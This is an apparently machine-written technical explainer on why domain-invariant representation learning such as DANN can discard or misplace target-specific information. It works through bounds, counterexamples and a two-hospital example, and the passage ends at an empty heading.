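# Why domain-invariant representation learning can discard target-specific information, and how to keep it

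## How two domains are matched, and what the target can lose

In unsupervised domain adaptation, a developer has labelled examples from one setting, the source, and only unlabelled inputs from another, the target, and wants a model that predicts accurately in the target. Each setting is a domain with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. The problem is common because labels cost money and raw data are often free. A developer can generate half a million labelled images of house numbers from computer fonts, but the model has to work on photographs of houses. A hospital can collect scans from a new machine long before a radiologist has annotated any of them.

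No method can solve this problem without assuming that source and target have something in common. In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that for any algorithm and any source data, there is some possible target on which the trained model does badly. One popular assumption is that the common part lies in the features a network learns. An encoder turns the input X into a list of numbers, the representation Z, and a classifier predicts Y from Z. If Z had the same distribution in both domains, the classifier would receive the same kinds of input in the target as in the source, and the hope is that its source accuracy would carry over.

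Matching removes differences between the domains whether or not they help predict the label. Some of those differences may contain information about the label that is found only in the target.

### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the inputs within each class look the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses the example of an outbreak, in which more of the people who cough have flu but the symptoms of flu stay the same. Under conditional shift, the inputs within a class change, as when the same kind of tumour looks different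 on another manufacturer's scanner.

*TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, illustrates the difference by creating covariate shift and conditional shift from a single dataset. For covariate shift, it picks a random point among the inputs and gives each row a weight that falls exponentially with distance from that point. The weight does not depend on the label, so the relation from input to label stays the same. For conditional shift, it uses a separate point for each class and normalises the weights within each class. Normalising across the whole dataset would generally change the class proportions too, which would add label shift.

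According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), covariate shift and label shift can both hold in the same problem, for instance when the input fully determines the label.

Features can have "the same distribution" in two senses. Marginal invariance requires only that Z has the same overall distribution in both domains, p_S(Z) = p_T(Z). Conditional invariance requires the same distribution within each class, p_S(Z | Y = y) = p_T(Z | Y = y) for every y. Conditional invariance cannot be checked directly without target labels, so the standard methods use marginal invariance instead.

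When the class proportions agree, conditional invariance implies marginal invariance. The reverse does not hold: an encoder could place target cats where the source dogs lie and target dogs where the source cats lie, and the overall distribution would match perfectly. When the proportions differ, the two requirements collide. Take two classes, let π_S and π_T be the share of class 1 in each domain, and suppose Z satisfies both requirements at once. Subtracting one overall distribution from the other gives

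(π_S − π_T) · (p(z | 1) − p(z | 0)) = 0.

Because π_S and π_T differ, the features must have the same distribution in both classes, so they carry no information about the label.

### How DANN matches the domains

The best-known matching method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced its central technique. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) described the full method, which was motivated by a theoretical bound on target error. DANN is still in use. In *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, Kharuk (2026) applies it, with its original training schedule, to simulated showers of cosmic-ray particles.

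DANN adds a discriminator to the encoder and classifier. The discriminator is an auxiliary classifier that receives Z and estimates the probability that Z came from the target. In the image experiments of Ganin and colleagues, each training step drew 128 images, half of them labeled source images and half unlabeled target images. The step then runs as follows.

1. The encoder computes Z for every image in the batch.
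2. The classifier predicts labels for the source half. The source loss is the average of log(1/q), where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
3. The discriminator predicts the domain of every image. Its loss is the average of log(1/r) over the source images plus the same average over the target images, where r is the probability that it gave to the correct domain.
4. All three components update their parameters.

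The updates follow from a single objective,

E = L_source − λ · L_disc,

where λ is a positive weight. Training looks for a saddle point of E: encoder and classifier parameters that make E as small as possible, and discriminator parameters that make it as large as possible. Because the discriminator's loss enters with a minus sign, making E large means telling the domains apart as well as possible. The encoder's parameters affect both terms. Lowering E with respect to them means keeping Z useful for source labels while making it useless for guessing the domain, and λ sets the rate at which one goal trades against the other.

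A discriminator reduced to guessing gives probability 1/2 to each domain, so each of the two averages in its loss equals log 2, about 0.69. The best possible discriminator has a total loss of 2 log 2 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the source and target features. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. The best discriminator is therefore reduced to guessing exactly when the features are marginally invariant. The discriminator's loss does not include the label Y, so it does not enforce a match within classes.

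There is a practical obstacle. Standard training software moves all parameters downhill on one loss, whereas this objective needs some parameters to go down and others to go up. The solution is the gradient reversal layer, which sits between encoder and discriminator and has no trainable parameters. On the forward pass it leaves Z unchanged. On the backward pass, when the software computes how each parameter affects the loss, it multiplies the gradient coming from the discriminator by −λ before passing it to the encoder. The discriminator sits above this layer, receives the ordinary gradient and gets better at its task. The encoder's parameters θ receive the reversed one:

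θ ← θ − μ · (∂L_source/∂θ − λ · ∂L_disc/∂θ),

with μ the learning rate. With a plus sign in place of the inner minus, the same procedure would make the domains easier to tell apart.

The weight λ does not start at full strength. Ganin and colleagues raised it according to

λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. Early on, the discriminator has learned little and its gradients are mostly noise, so the schedule keeps them from disturbing the encoder. It applies to the encoder only. The discriminator trains with a constant weight of 1, so that it learns as fast as the classifier. The 10 in the exponent was simply a choice that the team did not tune.

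A discriminator is one way to measure the gap between two sets of features. Maximum mean discrepancy instead compares the average similarity of pairs within each domain with the average similarity of pairs across domains. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total of amount moved times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other. Minimising either measure has the same aim as DANN, and both reach zero when the marginals match, even if the classes are misaligned. In more recent work on adversarial matching, *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trains the encoder on unlabelled source and target data together, so the target's structure helps shape the features, and only then fits a predictor to the source labels.

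### A case where the discarded information is harmless

The standard demonstration takes its source images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds. To build the target, MNIST-M, Ganin and colleagues cut random patches from colour photographs and inverted the pixels of each patch wherever a digit had ink. People can still read the digits easily, but the strokes and backgrounds no longer have the constant colours that a network trained on MNIST has learned from.

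A network trained on the source alone classified 52.25% of MNIST-M digits correctly. DANN reached 76.66%, and a network trained directly on labelled MNIST-M images reached 95.96%, so matching closed a little over half of the gap. The encoder has to discard the background, which carries no information about the digit. Kharuk treats this as the textbook case because discarding the background does not reduce accuracy. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, read the published accuracies on this task as support for the view that some invariant representation fits both domains well. If so, the remaining 19-point gap is a shortfall of training and not an unavoidable result of matching.

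Ganin and colleagues reported that the same method failed to adapt from MNIST digits to photographs of street numbers, which vary far more, though it succeeded in the opposite direction.

Discarding the background is harmless in MNIST-M because the background, which is constant in the source and varies in the target, is irrelevant to the digit label. In another dataset, a feature that is constant in the source and varies in the target could be the target's best predictor of the label. DANN's objective cannot distinguish these two cases because it contains no target labels.

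### A feature that predicts the label only in the target

The loss can be calculated exactly in a small example. Suppose a source hospital and a target hospital each have equal numbers of patients with a disease, labeled Y = +1, and without it, labeled Y = −1. A feature s, such as the result of a symptom checklist, is also +1 or −1 and matches Y for 80% of the patients in each class at both hospitals. A second feature u is the result of a blood test. The source hospital never runs the test, so u = 0 in all its records. The target hospital runs it on every patient, and there u is +1 or −1 and matches Y for 95% of the patients in each class.

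Someone with target labels would use the blood test and be right 95% of the time. Adding the checklist would not change any decision, because whenever the two disagree, the blood test is more likely to be right.

The first case is an encoder that must satisfy exact marginal invariance and can only keep or drop whole features. If it keeps u, a discriminator can identify every patient's domain, because u is 0 in the source and nonzero in the target. The encoder must therefore drop u, which leaves only s and limits target accuracy to 80%.

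On source data u is always 0, so a weight that multiplies u has no effect on the source loss and receives no gradient from it. Only the adversarial term acts on that weight, so even when λ is small, nothing counteracts its push to remove the blood test's influence. *Self-Paced Collaborative and Adversarial Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that, for images, a network built to minimise source error may lose domain-specific features that would help to classify the target.

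Real encoders can do more than keep or drop features, which changes the result. Consider an encoder that outputs s when u is 0 and outputs u otherwise. It is one fixed function and does not take the domain as an input. Z equals s in the source and u in the target, and both are +1 half of the time and −1 half of the time, so the marginals match exactly. The source accuracy is still 80%, and the target accuracy is 95%. If the encoder instead outputs −u when u is not 0, the marginals still match exactly and the source accuracy is the same, but the target accuracy is 5%. The source loss and the discriminator loss are identical for all three encoders, so DANN's objective cannot rank them. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a related example with a continuous input, where perfectly matched features put the two classes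 in reversed order.

This freedom exists because no patient record can occur in both hospitals. In *Domain Adaptation with Invariant Representation Learning*, Stojanov, Li and colleagues (2021) analysed the opposite case, where some region of inputs occurs in both domains but with different probabilities. A fixed encoder that keeps that region separate from all other inputs cannot match the marginals. The two hospitals share no such region, and the encoder can determine the domain from u.

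Conditional invariance removes the freedom and restores the 80% ceiling for every encoder. In the source, u is constant, so Z depends only on s and no classifier can exceed 80% accuracy on it. If Z has the same distribution within each class in the target, and the classes are balanced in both domains, the same limit applies there. Matching by class therefore rules out both the 5% failure and the 95% success. Wu and colleagues describe this loss in a setting with several sources, where requiring features to stay invariant within classes may discard many that would help in the target. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar tension as unresolved: overly aggressive invariance may suppress diagnostically relevant variation between demographic groups or imaging protocols.

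### Recovering the feature without target labels

A model can still learn to use u, even though no labelled patient had the blood test, because the checklist works in both hospitals and its predictions can stand in for the missing labels.

Let a be the unknown accuracy of u in the target, and suppose that s and u make their mistakes independently once the label is fixed. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a). The target hospital can count agreements without knowing a single diagnosis. In this example it finds agreement in 77% of patients, so

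0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.77, which gives 0.6a = 0.57 and a = 0.95.

The calculation also determines the sign. If a positive test had meant health, the agreement rate would have been 23% and a would have been 0.05.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves a general version. It uses a stable feature to produce pseudo-labels, provisional labels that stand in for the true ones. Let e₀ and e₁ be the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on the two classes. Then

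Pr(Y = 1 | u) = (Pr(pseudo-label = 1 | u) + e₀ − 1) / (e₀ + e₁ − 1).

If s itself is the pseudo-label and the blood test is positive, this is again (0.77 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 0.95. A second formula combines the two features by adding their log-odds. When the checklist and the blood test agree on a patient, they are right with probability 98.7%. When they disagree, the blood test is right with probability 82.6%.

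The recovery depends on several assumptions, and unlabelled data cannot confirm all of them.

- **The checklist keeps its accuracy.** If s were right only 75% of the time in the target, agreement would fall to 72.5% and the calculation would return 0.875 in place of 0.95.
- **The checklist is better than chance.** At 50% accuracy it would agree with any test half of the time, and the formula would divide by zero. A weak s also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 1.3 percentage points, and dividing by 0.6 turns this into 2.2 points on a.
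- **The errors are independent given the label.** This carries most of the weight. Suppose the blood test were only a noisy copy of the checklist, equal to s in 77% of patients regardless of the disease. The unlabelled data would look exactly the same, and the calculation would still return 95%, yet the true accuracy of u would be 66%.
- **The classes are balanced and the errors symmetric.** The one-line equation needs this. The general formula does not, but it needs the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on each class.

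The noisy copy is the serious objection because it can't be detected from target inputs, however many there are. Some other violations can be detected. For example, if the blood test failed only on patients whom the checklist also got wrong, agreement would be 85% and the calculated value of a would be 1.08, which is impossible.

Experiments suggest that the idea can work under imperfect conditions. In one synthetic test in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, the stable feature was right 75% of the time in every domain. The unstable feature was right 95% and 70% of the time in two training domains but only 10% in the test domain, so the best way to use it there was to reverse its predictions. Ordinary training scored 9.9%, a method restricted to stable features scored 74.9%, and the recovery procedure scored 89.2% without test labels, out of a possible 90%. In a second synthetic test,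 the stable feature directly influenced the unstable one, which breaks the independence assumption, but the procedure still scored 88.6%. The paper suggests that the violation may have been only weak in the test domain. On a real dataset of medical images, all the methods performed about equally once tuned. Unlike in the two-hospital example, the procedure had several labelled domains from which to learn which features are stable.

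### Erased and misplaced information

None of this works unless u is available when the calculation runs. If the encoder has dropped u, it cannot be recovered, but an encoder that has reversed the sign of u has lost no information. Target accuracy alone does not distinguish these two failures.

Information is erased when no classifier could recover it from Z. It is misplaced when it is still in Z but the classifier trained on the source maps it to the wrong label. The total accuracy lost in the target is the sum of the losses from erasure and misplacement. The loss from erasure is the best accuracy possible from the input X minus the best possible from Z. The loss from misplacement is the best accuracy possible from Z minus the accuracy of the source-trained classifier. For the two hospitals, the best accuracy possible from X is 95%, and the encoders compare as follows.

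| What Z contains | Marginals match | Match within classes | Target accuracy, source-trained classifier | Target accuracy, best classifier on Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s in both domains | yes | yes | 80% | 80% |
| s in the source, u in the target | yes | no | 95% | 95% |
| s in the source, −u in the target | yes | no | 5% | 95% |
| s and u in both domains | no | no | 80% if it ignores u | 95% |

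Keeping only s permanently loses 15 points. Reversing the blood test loses 90 points, but these are recoverable because no information is erased. Wu and colleagues call a feature label-flipping when its correlation with the label has opposite signs in source and target, and here the encoder itself created one. Keeping both features also erases nothing, but 15 points go unused because a classifier trained only on data where u is 0 cannot learn what a positive test means. A remedy therefore has to preserve target-specific information and give the model a way to learn what it means.

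If at least some target data is labelled, the failures can be told apart by freezing the encoder, fitting a new classifier to Z with the target labels, and comparing it with the old one. Johansson and colleagues did this with DANN on digits. They removed one digit class after another from the target while leaving the source complete, and DANN's target accuracy fell steadily. The refitted classifiers did almost as well as networks trained entirely on target labels, so most of the loss came from information that was still in Z but misplaced.

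That result does not carry over to every feature. The shape of a digit also predicts the label in the source, so the source loss preserves it throughout training, but it never preserves a feature like the blood test. Success with a refitted classifier proves that the information is still in Z, but failure is inconclusive because the classifier may have been too simple, or had too few labelled examples, to find it.

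## What has been proved about matching features

The bound on target error that motivated DANN is correct, but it has three terms, and training a model to predict source labels and match features across domains lowers only two of them. The third can rise during training, and without target labels nobody can tell whether it has.

### The bound and its third term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the bound in *A theory of learning from different domains*, for problems with two classes. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in source and target. Then every h in H satisfies

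ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + J.

The last term, J, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. The middle term, D, is a divergence. Two classifiers disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and D is the largest difference between those shares over all pairs in H.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the best joint error.

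1. Wherever h is wrong in the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target.
2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most D.
3. Wherever they disagree in the source, one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + D + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms sum to J.

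D involves no labels, so a developer can estimate it from raw inputs. The usual way is to train a classifier to separate source from target: the fewer mistakes it makes, the larger the divergence. DANN's discriminator has the same task. Estimating D from samples adds a further term to the bound,

4 · √((2d · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, d is the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are) and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With d = 1,000, a million inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 0.68. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting an error rate.

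The bound applies to DANN if the encoder is fixed and H contains only classifiers that read Z. D_Z and J_Z are the largest disagreement and smallest joint error for these classifiers, and D and J are the same terms for classifiers that read the original input X. Johansson and colleagues showed that D_Z ≤ D and J_Z ≥ J. Encoding an input and then classifying the result is one way of classifying the input, so the classifiers that read Z are a subset of those that read X. Restricting the set cannot increase the largest disagreement or reduce the smallest joint error.

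The example of the two hospitals shows how large the effect can be. As before, s is the checklist (80% accurate), and u is the target's blood test (95% accurate). In the table, H contains every function of Z, and the source-trained classifier has a source error of 0.20.

| What Z contains | D_Z | J_Z | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s in both domains | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
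| s in the source, u in the target | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| s in the source, −u in the target | 0 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| s and u in both domains | 1 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 0.20 if it ignores u |

DANN's objective cannot rank the first three encoders, and their bounds differ only in J_Z. Dropping the blood test raises J_Z from 0.25 to 0.40, and reversing its sign raises J_Z to 0.85. The last encoder keeps everything and has the lowest possible J_Z, but its bound is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) point out in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that minimising two terms of the bound can increase the third by an arbitrary amount.

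A large J_Z does more than weaken a guarantee. Because J_Z is the smallest possible joint error, the target error is at least J_Z − ε_S(h). If the features match perfectly, D_Z is 0, and the target error lies between two limits:

J_Z − ε_S(h) ≤ ε_T(h) ≤ J_Z + ε_S(h).

The better the classifier does on the source, the closer its target error comes to J_Z, the only quantity that training never measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that matching the marginals cannot make the target error small if the best shared classifier is bad. Strictly, this holds only for classifiers that do well on the source, which are the ones that training produces.

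### Perfect matches that reverse the labels

In the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues, the encoder raises the lowest possible joint error from 0 to 1. Source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, with label 0 up to −1/2 and label 1 above it. Target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 from 3/2 up. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, correctly labels every input in both domains.

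The encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. This is a single function of the input, because the source lies below zero and the target above it. Both sets of features are now uniform between 0 and 1, so every measure of divergence between them is zero. But the labels conflict throughout this range. Above 1/2 the source label is 1 and the target label is 0, and below 1/2 they are reversed. For example, the source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8 both become 0.8, but their labels are 1 and 0. Any prediction at a given value of z is therefore wrong in exactly one of the two domains. A classifier's source and target errors always add up to 1, so a perfect source classifier is wrong on every target input.

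An encoder that instead sends each target input x to 2 − x would have worked. The features are again uniform between 0 and 1, but the label is now 1 above 1/2 in both domains, so one classifier is right everywhere. Both encoders score the same on DANN's objective. Neither erases information, but the first matches target inputs to source inputs with the opposite label.

Johansson and colleagues get the same result with an encoder that keeps only one of two variables. Their inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 exactly when x₂ is positive. The source covers two opposite quarters of the square evenly, and the target covers the other two.

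| Quarter | Domain | Sign of x₁ | Sign of x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | source | − | + | 1 |
| Lower right | source | + | − | 0 |
| Upper right | target | + | + | 1 |
| Lower left | target | − | − | 0 |

Each coordinate on its own is uniform between −1 and 1 in both domains, so keeping either one gives a perfect match. Keeping x₂ works, because the label is 1 whenever x₂ is positive. Keeping x₁ fails. In the source the label is 1 when x₁ is negative, and a classifier can learn that rule without a single error, but in the target the rule is wrong on every input. (The paper's text prints x₂ for both the success and the failure. As the table shows, the variable that fails is x₁.)

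The assumptions in this problem are generous, since the relation between input and label is the same in both domains and a matched representation, x₂, predicts the label perfectly in each. So matching can fail to find a good matched encoder even when one exists.

A better algorithm can't solve the problem in general either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this with a construction like this one. The points on a long line are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The source consists of the odd points, all with label 0. The target consists of the even points, whose labels are either all 0 or all 1. Each classifier in H cuts the line once, so two classifiers disagree only between their cuts. Any such stretch contains nearly equal shares of the odd and the even points, which makes D almost zero. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point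 occurs in both domains. Yet an algorithm receives the same data whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1. Its average errors in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it gets half or more of the target wrong on average.

The paper concludes that, even under covariate shift, neither a small D nor a small J alone is enough for successful adaptation. Together they are enough, with or without covariate shift.

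### A loss that unlabelled data cannot reveal

Even if the relation between X and Y is the same in both domains, the relation between Z and Y may not be. An encoder can send several inputs to the same z, and the domains may contain those inputs in different proportions. Johansson and colleagues define a quantity for the resulting error, the excess target information loss. For a classifier f that reads Z,

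η = average over target features z of [L_T(z) − L_S(z)].

Here L_T(z) is the expected loss of f at z when the label follows the target's relation between Z and Y, and L_S(z) is the expected loss under the source's relation. (The original definition also compares each part with the loss given X, but those terms cancel.) So η is the actual target loss minus the loss f would have on the target if the relation between Z and Y were the same as in the source. In both counterexamples, a perfect source classifier has η = 1 because it misclassifies every target example but would make no errors under the source's relation.

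If the encoder is invertible, each z comes from a single x. The label then follows p(Y | x) in either domain, L_T and L_S are equal, and η is zero. The encoder must be invertible across the two domains together. The encoder of Zhao and colleagues is invertible within the source and within the target, but it maps −0.2 and 1.8 to the same point. However, an invertible encoder cannot make the source cover more of the target than it already did.

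Despite its name, η measures misplaced information and can be zero when information is erased. Among the two-hospital encoders, the one that reverses the blood test has η = 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The one that drops the test has η = 0 because the checklist means the same at both hospitals, even though its target accuracy is 15 points lower than it could be. The one that happens to use the test correctly has η = −0.15.

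Calculating η requires p_T(Y | z), and therefore target labels. No indirect estimate can replace them in general, as the square shows. Suppose the label were instead 1 when x₁ is negative. The source labels and target inputs would not change, but x₁ would now be the right variable to keep instead of x₂. The two values of η would swap, while any estimate based on source labels and target inputs would stay the same.

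### Covering the target without matching it

A classifier can also work well in the target without equal feature distributions. Suppose a feature takes two values and predicts the label perfectly in both domains. The values split 50 to 50 in the source and 90 to 10 in the target. The source contains plenty of examples of both values, so a classifier trained there makes no errors in the target. But D_Z is 0.4, and an encoder that reduced it to zero would have to map some target inputs to the wrong value.

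Johansson and colleagues therefore propose a bound based on support, the region where a distribution has any probability. Its first part is the source loss, with each example weighted by p_T(z)/p_S(z) wherever the source density is at least some threshold c. The second is a penalty for target features where the source density is below c, and the third is η. A developer can estimate the first two. In the two-value example, with probabilities in place of densities, the penalty is zero for any c up to 0.5.

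Maximum mean discrepancy and the support penalty can rank two problems in opposite orders. The paper gives one pair of distributions in which the source covers the whole target and another in which it covers only part. The rule for the target is learnable only in the first pair. Yet maximum mean discrepancy is smaller for the second, so a method that minimises it would treat the harder problem as the easier one. With c = 0.2, the support penalty is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

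This approach has limits. A low threshold allows very large weights, which makes the estimate noisy. If source and target do not overlap at all, as when an encoder keeps the blood test, the bound is uninformative. The bound also still contains η. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues likewise relax the matching requirement and state the assumptions under which their relaxed version is justified.

Reweighting the source examples also relies on the labels following the same rule in both domains. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives two problems with the same source data and target inputs but opposite target labels. Reweighting the source to resemble the target cuts the error from 1 to almost 0 in the first problem, but raises it from 0 to almost 1 in the second.

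### When the class proportions differ

If the class proportions differ between source and target but the feature distributions match perfectly, some feature values must have different class probabilities in the two domains. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) proves this in two lines. If p(Z) and p(Y | Z) were both the same in the two domains, their product, the joint distribution of Z and Y, would also be the same, and summing it over Z would give equal class proportions.

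Zhao and colleagues put a number on the damage. Their bound uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured in bits so that its maximum is 1. Let d_Y be this distance between the class proportions of the two domains, and d_Z the distance between their features. If d_Y is at least d_Z, every classifier on Z satisfies

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

The proof bounds d_Y, the distance between the true source labels and the true target labels, by comparing each with its predictions. True and predicted labels are at most √ε_S apart in the source and at most √ε_T apart in the target. The two sets of predictions are at most d_Z apart, because applying one classifier to both sets of features cannot increase the distance between them. By the triangle inequality, d_Y ≤ √ε_S + d_Z + √ε_T. Subtracting d_Z from both sides and squaring gives the result, since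 (√a + √b)² ≤ 2(a + b).

If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, the average of the two label distributions has 70% positives. The Kullback–Leibler divergences from this average are 0.126 bits for the source and 0.168 bits for the target, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.147 bits. With perfectly matched features, the joint error is at least half of that, or about 0.07.

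A counting argument gives a much stronger result. If the features match, the classifier predicts "positive" for the same share q of inputs in both domains. Its error is then at least |q − 0.5| in the source, where half the inputs are positive, and at least |q − 0.9| in the target, where 90% are. These two errors add up to at least 0.40 for any q. A classifier with no source errors therefore has a target accuracy of at most 60%, whereas calling every target input positive would give 90%.

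The counting argument extends to imperfect matches. Let V be the total variation distance between the features, the largest difference in probability that the two domains give to any set of feature values. The prediction rates can then differ by at most V, so

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |π_S − π_T| − V,

where π_S and π_T are the shares of positives. For a classifier to be perfect in both domains here, V must be at least 0.4. A discriminator that sees equal numbers of source and target features could then identify the domain correctly at least 70% of the time. DANN trains the encoder to prevent exactly that.

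Zhao and colleagues infer that, under these conditions, lowering the source error while matching the features will only increase the target error. Their theorem supports the slightly weaker claim that the lowest possible target error rises as the source error falls. The actual target error may have been above that level all along. They examine what happens during training in their digit experiments. They acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible, since it is 0 in their own counterexample, where the joint error is 1. The counting bound is also 0 there, because the class proportions are equal. Reversed labels and unequal class proportions are separate reasons matching can fail.

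In some tasks, the difference in proportions between domains is part of what the model must measure. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) applies the lower bound to models that count objects in images, where one domain may be more crowded than the other. An encoder that hides this difference removes information the model needs for counting, so the paper argues for preserving the difference.

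Matching features can also fail when class proportions are equal, because the mix within a class can differ between domains. If the dogs in the source are mostly spaniels and those in the target are mostly terriers, a feature that correctly describes a dog's shape will have different distributions in the two domains, even within the class "dog". *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, both marginal and conditional invariance can rule out the features that determine the label, even with infinite data.

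The lower bound still holds when each domain has its own encoder, as Zhao and colleagues prove in a corollary. The counting argument depends only on the rate of positive predictions, not on how the features are computed, and that rate is the same in both domains as long as the features match and the domains share one classifier. The rates can differ, and the bound no longer applies, if the classifier also receives the domain as input or if the features are allowed to differ in the way the class proportions do. Methods based on generalized label shift take the second approach.

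### When matching does line up the classes

Some problems leave matching no wrong answer. In *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) replace the usual upper bound with an equation. For the best source classifier on Z,

target loss = source loss + conditional label divergence + covariate shift of Z.

The derivation uses a hybrid domain, in which the features follow the target's distribution and the labels given each feature follow the source's. Moving from the source to the hybrid changes only how often each z occurs, which gives the covariate-shift term. The conditional label divergence comes from the remaining step, from the hybrid to the target, which changes only the distribution of labels given z. For this classifier and the same loss function, this second term equals η. DANN controls only the covariate-shift term,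 so matching is safe when it also forces the conditional label divergence to zero.

The paper changes the target in Johansson and colleagues' square example. The source stays the same, but every target input now has x₁ = 0, while x₂ is uniform between −1 and 1 and its sign still determines the label. Keeping x₁ no longer gives a match, because x₁ varies in the source and is constant in the target. Only x₂ matches, and it is the variable that determines the label. Wu, Guo and colleagues explain DANN's success from MNIST to MNIST-M in the same way, saying that the shape of the digit is the only useful signal both domains share once the backgrounds have changed.

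This argument depends on how restricted the encoder is. An encoder that can compute any function could output x₂ when x₁ is not 0 and −x₂ when x₁ is 0. The features would still match perfectly and the source classifier would still be perfect, but every target prediction would be wrong. An encoder for digits could in principle do the same by detecting a coloured background and swapping the classes. DANN's 77% accuracy on MNIST-M shows that its trained encoder mostly did not do this. The equation cannot explain why, because it describes encoders but not which one training produces.

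### Linking a target-only feature to shared ones

A second kind of positive result applies to features that never occur in the source, like the blood test. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011), in *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces*, consider a model that learns from the star ratings of book reviews and must predict the ratings of kitchen appliances. Reviewers of appliances write that something is "a breeze" to clean, a phrase that does not occur in the book reviews. But in unlabelled appliance reviews, "a breeze" tends to occur together with "excellent" and "good", and the model can learn from the book reviews how those words relate to ratings.

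The result needs two assumptions. First, a single linear rule gives the expected rating in both domains. Second, for each domain, a developer can use unlabelled data to learn a projection that reduces the features to fewer dimensions without losing anything the rule needs.

A two-feature example shows how this determines the missing weight. Let a be the count of "excellent" in an appliance review and b the count of "a breeze", and suppose the target projection keeps only the sum a + b. By the second assumption, the predicted rating depends on w(a + b) for some weight w. In the book reviews b is always 0, so their ratings determine w as the weight of "excellent". The weight of "a breeze" must also be w, although no labelled review contained the phrase. If "a breeze" tended to occur where "excellent" did not, the projection might keep a − b instead, and the weight of "a breeze" would be −w.

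The general theorem says that transfer is perfect if the shared features, after projection, span every direction that the target features span. Any predictor of this form that is optimal on the source is then optimal on the target. With n labelled source examples, the expected excess squared error is at most

(1/n) · Σ 1/vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the variance of the source examples along the i-th target direction, on a scale where the target's own variance is 1 and the noise in the ratings has variance at most 1. A single direction with a variance of 0.01 adds as much to the sum as a hundred directions with a variance of 1. But the whole expression goes to zero as n grows, whereas D and J stay in the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues however much data there is. The theorem can hold even if D is large, since nothing requires the features to hide which domain they came from.

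In the experiments, target-only features received on average 9.5% of the squared weight for product reviews. They received 32% for labelling parts of speech, with newspaper text and biomedical abstracts as the domains. A model trained on book reviews gave high positive weights to "dishwasher" and "works great" and negative ones to "broke" and "warranty". For the eight pairs of product types that shared little vocabulary, the method consistently beat a model trained on the source alone.

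Blitzer and colleagues also tested the assumptions. A single predictor for books and kitchen appliances had a mean squared error of 1.38 on books, compared with 1.35 for one trained only on books. Projecting the features raised the error on electronics reviews from 1.21 to 1.23. The second assumption held less well for part-of-speech tagging, where projection raised the error on newspaper text from 3.7% to 4.8%. Testing the first assumption requires labels from both domains, so a developer without target labels can only assume it holds.

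The two hospitals violate it. With labels of +1 and −1, the expected label is 0.60s in the source and 0.16s + 0.81u in the target, so no single linear rule fits both. The weight on s is smaller in the target because the checklist adds little once the blood test is known. The earlier log-odds calculation handles this case, under its own assumptions.

### What the proofs leave open

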